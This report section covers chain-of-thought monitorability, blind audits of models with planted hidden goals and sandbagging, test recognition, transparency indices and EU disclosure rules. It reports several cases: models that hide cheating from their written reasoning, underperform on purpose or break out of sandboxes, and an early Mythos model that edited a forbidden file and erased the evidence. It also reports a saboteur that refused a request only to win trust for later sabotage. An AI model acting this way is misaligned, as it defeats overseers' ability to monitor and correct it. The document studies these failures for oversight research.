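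The best-known proposal is to avoid grading the reasoning during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's output, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the deduction by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both, and monitors can't detect the second by reading the reasoning.

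OpenAI has accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It reported no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy of avoiding such grading because it expects that enough of it would eventually damage monitorability. The evidence so far suggests that small amounts are tolerable, but nobody has established the limit.

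If developers leave the reasoning alone, they can't train it to be presentable. Davies and Bearman note that raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information, and that competitors could train their own models on it. Both are reasons to hide it from the public. A rule against training the reasoning, meant to keep it useful to the developer's monitors, may therefore leave users with a summary or nothing. A refused loan applicant would gain little from such a rule.

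The rule also doesn't remove every pressure on the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning can become less monitorable when the training reward doesn't match what the developer wants. It also cites work suggesting that grading only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

Another option is to use a smaller model that writes more. OpenAI found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computing power and time. If each of its tokens cost a fifth as much but it wrote eight times as many, each answer would cost 1.6 times as much. A bank might accept that for loan decisions, but a company that handles millions of routine questions a day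 has a strong reason to avoid the extra expense.

Developers can also choose an architecture that makes models do complex reasoning in text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI instead let its models compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This change appears to make them more capable and possibly less transparent. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed press reports about Astra's design. If the reports are right, keeping the older design would have meant giving up some capability.

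Part of the decline comes from ordinary progress, which is much harder to give up. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models do more without written reasoning as their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Avoiding bad training practices might slow the decline, but the results give little reason to think it would stop it.

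Competition makes it harder for developers to keep reasoning readable. A developer that makes sacrifices for readability may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone made them. Davies and Bearman hope that shared disclosure would reassure each company that its rivals are making the same sacrifices, and would embarrass any that let monitorability decline. Astra is a discouraging test of whether embarrassment works. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, but released the model anyway.

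## Blind audits of models with a planted goal

The hint tests of written reasoning work because researchers plant the influence themselves. A blind audit does the same with a whole goal or habit. A red team trains the goal or habit into a model, and usually trains the model not to reveal it. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. Researchers can repeat the exercise with different kinds of access to the model and measure how often each kind is enough to find what was planted.

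### The hidden-objective game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, so the best-scoring answer is not always the best one. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this objective.

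Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits one of several techniques used in the game, looking at which features became active inside the model, with revealing the objective.

Three of the four teams found the concealed goal, which shows that people can do it, but four teams are too few to estimate how often. The true success rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

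Researchers can repeat an audit with AI agents as often as they like, because each run starts afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the planted objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective, which suggests that conversation alone was rarely enough for these agents. The rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this audit to develop them.

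### Models that hide what they can do

AISI ran a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. Sandbagging matters because developers choose safeguards partly by testing for dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. It did not train the other three to sandbag, but it gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

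The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which here were simple detectors trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score as flagging every model.

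The probes detected deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they were also set off by the distracting habits the red team had given the models. Training was more useful, since a single correct example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. A developer could therefore remove sandbagging without learning whether it had been there, which helps safety more than transparency.

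### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 toolkits

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to get enough audits for reliable comparisons. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it, an approach inspired by the hidden-objective game. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

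An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each toolkit. Every toolkit included ordinary chat, and most included one other tool. The investigator ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format; a helper model writes many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
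| Model writes the user's side of the chat; a helper model writes many prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Investigator writes the start of the model's reply; a helper model writes many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from an automated agent that tests for misbehaviour | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

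The three best tools work without looking inside the model, but they need more than a normal chat window because the auditor has to control the text around the conversation, such as the markers that show whose turn it is. "Black-box access" can therefore mean different things, and a rule that guarantees it to auditors should specify what they can control.

The models' training mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% of audits of models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on average on models with the stronger concealment training.

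A stronger investigator would probably do better than these figures, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to use tools better as they improve. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who gave a regulator ten suspicions, at least nine of them wrong, would leave most of the work undone. AuditBench also contains no models without a planted behavior, so it can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one.

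### Evidence that an investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Learned features, which researchers also use as units in attribution graphs, show both sides of this gap.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. Some models had learned it from documents and had the milder concealment training. When the investigator could only chat with these models, it found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. When it also had a list of active features, many of them about regulation and AI governance, it asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16.

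Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its features, for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, was a strong clue. But the investigators mostly asked general questions about puzzles and code and never worked out that the model was faking solutions.

Some tools hurt investigations by producing false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and investigators wasted time on those confessions. Investigators also underused other tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could make the model continue raw text, they didn't try it. The helper model probably raised success rates so much because it did this work for them.

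*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found similar unevenness in a medical setting. The researchers planted biases in 163 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. All three of their white-box tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. When the auditor could only chat with the models, it did better on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Written reasoning was therefore often the most useful evidence, and reading it required no access to the model's internals.

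### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted goals is informative about real models only if real goals are about as hard to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with brief extra training on one narrow subject, whereas ordinary training might produce an unwanted goal gradually, from millions of varied examples. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the brief training changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose goals arose naturally.

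Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a habit affects whether it can be identified. They used seven methods to give small models three harmless habits, including a fixation on submarines when discussing military matters. They adjusted the training so that versions of a model showed the habit about equally often. Then they tried to identify the habits with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when they mixed the habit into one of the developer's original training stages, which is closer to how a real habit might arise. It averaged 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers.

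The tools in these tests also compared each model with a copy that lacked the habit. They generally did worse without that comparison, and developers of frontier models often have no such copy.

But greater realism doesn't always make a goal harder to find. Wang and colleagues found that planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that hide the behaviour. Some models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so questioning them revealed nothing. In one collection of models, a simple tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. In their medical models, however, an internal tool revealed less about gender bias when chat quality was higher.

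Sandbagging that arises naturally could also be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging that is trained in. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed its own reason to underperform might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might adapt to resist the tests. Nobody has a set of natural hidden goals with known answers to check against, so the direction of the error remains uncertain.

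### Internal inspection before release

Anthropic has used several of these methods on its models before release, and reports the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and learned features. It also used automated auditing agents to assess Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The most striking findings came from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which an early version gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have touched, removed the evidence and called this innocent tidying. Representations of concealment and strategic manipulation were active in the model, and a tool that turns its internal activity into words produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". In June, Anthropic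 reported similar signs that Mythos 5 was aware some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them.

Here the researchers already had a suspicious action, and internal inspection helped them interpret it. Finding a goal that hasn't yet produced any suspicious action is much harder. The verbal descriptions may also be wrong, since another model generates them. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool in AuditBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the oracles' answers were sometimes too general or noisy to guide an investigation.

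Anthropic has also run a blind test of the behavioural part of its pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data. Two other versions had no such training. An auditing agent ran the tests from a real pre-release audit on each model, using about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher who usually reviews these audits then had two hours to go through the results, and he identified all five models correctly.

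The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the flags got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The person found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The test was easy in one important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors.

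### Models that recognise a test

In one of those conversations, an employee pressured a saboteur to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused. But in its written reasoning, it stated that it had a hidden goal of sabotage and asked whether the request was a test. If so, it reasoned, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as evidence of good behaviour.

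A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them makes test results look too good. Suppose a model misuses a stray password in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests, testers will see the misuse in 6% of all tests. If it recognises 95%, they will see it in 0.5%.

Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Models don't always voice these suspicions, so Anthropic also examines their internals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 bases the reliability of the whole alignment assessment on these internal analyses.

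cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how this works for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated it as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this to a concrete choice the model made. The table below sets those results beside Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports how often models used credentials or files outside a deliberately weak sandbox.

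| Model | Audit conversations scoring 6 or more | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 broke out of the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1, but it also recognised tests more often. Recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because Opus 5.5 broke out almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2 while recognising tests about as often as Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence, though, since the two columns come from different tests.

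Measuring the effect of test recognition directly would be better. Anthropic's researchers suppressed one Mythos model's internal representations of being tested, and its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in recent earlier models. This kind of experiment estimates how much of a model's good behaviour depends on thinking that someone is checking. But cheema argues that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed that model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results. Anthropic concedes that recognition makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its case the possibility that recognition is more common than the company believes.

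A separate doubt concerns the evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that they come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A blind audit avoids part of this problem, because its findings can be checked against the red team's record of the planted goal.

### A detection rate as a threshold

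Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an auditor would notice if the bank's loan network secretly penalised certain neighbourhoods. An independent laboratory could train 40 copies of the network, 20 with a hidden penalty and 20 without, and ask the auditor to sort them. To pass, the auditor might have to find at least 18 of the 20 penalties and flag no more than two clean copies. This specifies who has to learn what, with what access, and by what test. The laboratory can settle disputes by checking which copies it trained with the penalty.

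The sandbagging game had such a rule. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each innocent model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. The evidence requirement matters if the auditor must convince someone else, such as a court.

Showing that an audit meets a strict threshold requires many models with planted goals. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught three saboteurs out of three, but a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would do the same about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 80% of planted goals, an auditor would have to find 14 out of 14. To show a rate of at least 95%, the auditor would have to find 59 out of 59. Producing that many test models is feasible for a small loan network but much more expensive for a frontier model.

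The developer shouldn't choose how to plant the goals. In AuditBench, that choice could more than halve the auditing success rate, so a developer could pass by planting goals in a way that makes them easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways, and a regulator could require the same. The result would apply only to auditors whose skill, time and access are similar to those of the auditors in the test.

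Even then, meeting the threshold would certify the audit, not the model. If an audit misses crudely planted goals, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. Passing is weaker evidence about whether it would find them. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, as in the tracing example, and her method never raises false alarms. If the method finds 58% of hidden goals, a clean result should lower her suspicion to about 4.5%, but if it finds 22%, only to about 8%. She can measure both detection rates on planted models, but she doesn't know which of them, if either, applies to a goal that arose by accident.

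## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and what developers publish

The auditors in these games could at least question the models they examined, but most people outside a developer have only what it publishes, which is largely process documentation. Researchers have designed standard documents for such disclosures, and a university-led index scores companies on how much they disclose. EU law has also required some disclosure since August 2025.

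### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The card identifies the developer and version, and describes the model's intended and unsuitable uses, training, testing, known limits and ethical concerns. They also recommended reporting test results separately for different groups of people, which is probably the card's most useful feature. A card for the bank's loan network might show that it wrongly rejects 4% of reliable borrowers overall but 11% of those under 25, a difference that the average alone would hide.

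A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it doesn't suit and who maintains it. For the loan network, a good datasheet would state that the records cover only people to whom the bank lent money, so the training data include no refused applicants who would have repaid.

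Developers fill in both documents about their own products and can leave out whatever they like. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies had published about their flagship models. Many had a model card or technical report, but these documents generally lacked essential information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic facts such as size and architecture.

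The companies disclosed much more about what their models could do. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. Only two companies released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests.

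Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up.

### How the index scores disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published three editions since October 2023. Each edition has 100 yes/no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies.

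In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources behind the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. The researchers based the indicators on the literature about AI transparency, industry developments and their experience with earlier editions. An advisory board and outside researchers reviewed them. Each indicator comes with an example and notes on what would satisfy it.

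The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report addressing all the indicators, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with the help of an AI agent that searched the same sources. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to review everything.

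Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies received their draft scores and could object, clarify or publish more. This stage changed the disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators per company and raised the average score by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process.

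A company can also earn a point without giving the information. For example, if its cloud supplier holds the figures for energy use, the company can earn that point by saying so and naming the supplier. This is a fair rule, because a company can't publish what it doesn't know.

### What the scores show

| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest |
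|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 40 | 95 |

The researchers changed most of the indicators and made several stricter, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not show that companies disclosed a third less. In earlier editions, for instance, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

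The mix of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 with an average score of 21.5, while the other nine companies averaged 49.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 one. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

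Individual scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The change in method probably doesn't explain most of their fall, because Amazon was also scored on the new indicators and lost only two points. Mistral may have dropped partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to write it in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, the use of their models and the effects of that use.

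| Subject | Average share of indicators satisfied |
|---|---|
| Size, make-up and accessibility of the training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact, such as which products and customers rely on the model | 29% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Safeguards for companies that build on the model | 75% |

No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

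Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their data, and competition gives them a reason to hide how much computing power they use. But IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on resources, so disclosure is possible despite these pressures. The three top scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did so and averaged 30. The index leaves out nonprofit developers, including the one behind Olmo.

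*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reported the results of the 2025 edition in October 2026, when that edition was still the latest.

### Two companies with a score of 40

Suppose two companies each satisfy 40 indicators.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Resources behind the model (34 indicators) | 29 | 2 |
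| The model, its tests and release (30) | 6 | 14 |
| Use after release (36) | 5 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Company A has published its data sources, the number of chips it used, its electricity consumption and its costs. Company B has published the risks it tested for, the outside parties it hired to test them, its safeguards and its procedure for reporting misuse.

If a regulator hears that both companies' chatbots have explained how to make explosives, it can learn from Company B's documents whether the company tested for this risk and how to report the problem. Company A's documents include neither piece of information. An authority that handles copyright complaints would find plenty of information from Company A and almost none from Company B.

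The total score weights every indicator equally, so publishing an organisation chart adds as much to it as naming the outside evaluators of a model's risks. Equal weighting is defensible in an index meant to compare companies and put pressure on them, but it makes the total a poor threshold for regulation. A rule that required a score of at least 60 would let each company choose which 40 things to keep secret. A regulator would do better to list the items it needs for a particular purpose and require all of them.

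### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to this. They have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the documentation duties for high-risk systems such as the bank's network. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign it have to show compliance with the law another way. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The developer xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

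The transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which signatories can fill in and keep up to date. Different readers receive different items from the form.

| Reader | Main items | How they get them |
|---|---|---|
| Companies building on the model | Intended and prohibited uses, licence, types of input and output, what they need to integrate the model, type and origin of training data | The developer provides them without waiting for a request |
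| AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission | Most of the above, plus design choices and the reasons for them, how the developer obtained and cleaned the data, checks for bias, computing power and energy used in training | On request |
| National authorities | Largely the same as the AI Office, with some figures given only as ranges | On request, through the AI Office, where they need them for their own supervision |

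According to the European Commission, the law requires the developer to make the documentation available to companies that build on its model, and to authorities when they ask. The public has no right to see the form, although the code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of it.

Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot for a bank on someone else's model. The firm should learn that the model accepts images, that its licence allows commercial use and that the developer advises against using it for credit decisions. It needn't learn how much electricity the training used, because that wouldn't help it build a safe chatbot. The form therefore states who gets which information more precisely than the index does. It is less precise about how good the information must be. For example, whether one paragraph on bias checks is enough depends on what the AI Office accepts.

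### The public summary of training content

The law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the Commission must take trade secrets into account. The legal text is included in *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, the law firm Sidley's copy of the official documents. Open-source developers must publish the summary too, although most are exempt from the documentation duties.

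The European Commission settled what "sufficiently detailed" means by publishing a mandatory template in July 2025. In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives the size of each type of content within broad ranges. In the second, it describes its sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The last part covers how the developer processed the data, for example to respect copyright owners' opt-outs. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail varies by source to protect trade secrets.

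For scraped websites, a large developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took. Suppose it scraped three million domains and lists 300,000. A newspaper whose site ranks 40th can see that it is on the list, but not which of its articles the developer used. A photographer whose portfolio ranks 900,000th won't be on the list, so she can't tell from the summary whether the developer scraped her site.

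Developers can be even vaguer about other sources. Scannell (2025), in *EU Releases AI Training Data Template*, notes that developers need to name certain private datasets only if their use is already publicly known. The Commission recommends that developers answer copyright owners who ask whether their domains were scraped, but nothing obliges them to reply. The template thus gives "sufficiently detailed" a testable meaning, but the level of detail is more useful to people studying the industry than to people trying to protect their own work.

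### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules, and large developers were slow to comply. In March 2026 an official complained that they were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, had published detailed summaries, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions.

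Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

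More than 30 companies received information requests from the EU, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, later told journalists that about ten requests concerned safety and about 20 concerned copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The copyright and training data requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office therefore started with the easiest violation to prove, a missing document. It is still unknown whether it will also challenge published summaries that contain little information.

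The next formal steps will probably concern security incidents instead. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the Commission plans to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

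The office also opened channels for complaints. A company that builds on a model can report the developer for withholding documentation. But the general complaints tool doesn't cover model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The public summary is meant partly for the photographer, who can't use either channel to complain about a bad summary.

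### Publishing without checking

One objection to all these instruments is that publishing can become a formality, where companies fill in forms and researchers or officials confirm that the boxes contain text, but nobody finds out whether it is true.

A company that invented plausible figures could score as well on the index as an honest one, because the index rewards disclosure and its researchers have no access to company records. IBM earned a point for stating that its model cost about $10 million, with $4 million spent on data processing and $2 million on each of three other items. The items add up to the total, but outsiders can't compare them with IBM's accounts. Wan and colleagues say that estimating such costs from outside is very difficult.

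Forms can be useful even before anyone checks them. For the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to produce it. A company that has to state how it selected its data needs someone who knows the answer, and investigators can consult the record later if they need it. Publication also makes some false statements riskier. An employee who knows a statement is false can report it anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and misleading answers to a formal request can lead to a fine.

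Outsiders can check a few claims. If a developer identifies its crawler, a website's owner can search her server logs for its visits and compare them with the developer's published list of domains. If a large site has logged millions of visits but isn't on the list, its owner has good reason to ask why. Outsiders can't check claims about a private dataset or a training budget this way.

An inspector wouldn't need to verify every statement to make the forms credible. If a developer's documentation contains 100 checkable statements and ten are false, an inspector who picks ten at random and demands the underlying records has a 67% chance of finding at least one false one. Checking 20 raises the chance to 90%. The AI Office already has the power to request such records.

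Random checks work best for claims that can be compared with independent evidence, such as a cloud supplier's invoice for computing power. Checking what data a model was trained on requires access to that data, and only IBM among the 13 companies gives it to outsiders such as auditors.

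## Olmo: a language model developed in the open

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, lets anyone download the data used to train its Olmo language models, along with nearly everything else it produced while making them. Olmo therefore shows how much outsiders can trace when a developer releases this much.

### What Ai2 releases and what others found

Ai2 publishes its models' finished parameters and the steps that led to them, while companies such as DeepSeek publish the parameters but much less about how they made the model. *Olmo 3* describes Ai2's main model family, which Ai2 released in November 2025 and updated as Olmo 3.1 a month later. *Introducing Olmicro* covers Ai2's newest language models, which came out on 30 November 2026 and are small enough for researchers with modest hardware.

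| | Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion and 32 billion | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Main training text | 5.9 trillion tokens, public | Up to 5.07 trillion tokens, public |
| Examples for training it to chat | Public | None (no chat training) |
| Versions saved during training | From each major stage | 1,707 |
| Code, training logs and test results | Public | Public |

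The saved versions, called checkpoints, let researchers find out when a behaviour appeared, or resume training from that point with different data. Ai2 reports that an outside team tested a series of checkpoints and found that maths skills tend to appear in roughly the order schools teach them, although the model reads its data in shuffled order. Researchers at Oxford used the training text to study why language models often prefer one of two equivalent sentences, such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" and its reverse. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* reports that the preference follows what the model read in training.

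The most useful findings concern faults that Ai2 had not planned. After the main training, developers usually show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one marked as better. Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined these pairs for Olmo 3. The training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more willing to fulfil harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the other refused. It also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that developers would be unlikely to test for.

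Researchers know to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model card could have reported the first change. The developer didn't know about the fan fiction, so it could not have reported it. Goodfire notes that the people who assembled the roughly 260,000 pairs were trying hard to build the best models possible.

### Matching an answer to the training text

OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 offers alongside its models, finds passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain how it searches the 3.2 billion documents behind Olmo 2, or 4.6 trillion tokens. In one of their examples, Olmo's answer includes the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool processes an answer in five steps:

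1. It finds the longest match that starts at each token. From "The", the match runs to the comma after "Fair". From "space", it ends at the same comma, so the tool drops this shorter match.
2. It keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A stock phrase such as "it is one of the" would probably not survive.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each remaining match.
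4. It merges overlapping matches, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words fit the question and answer, and highlights the passages with the most relevant sources most brightly.

For the Space Needle sentence, the tool displays ten documents. The user can open one to see the passage in context, and can usually follow a link to the original web page.

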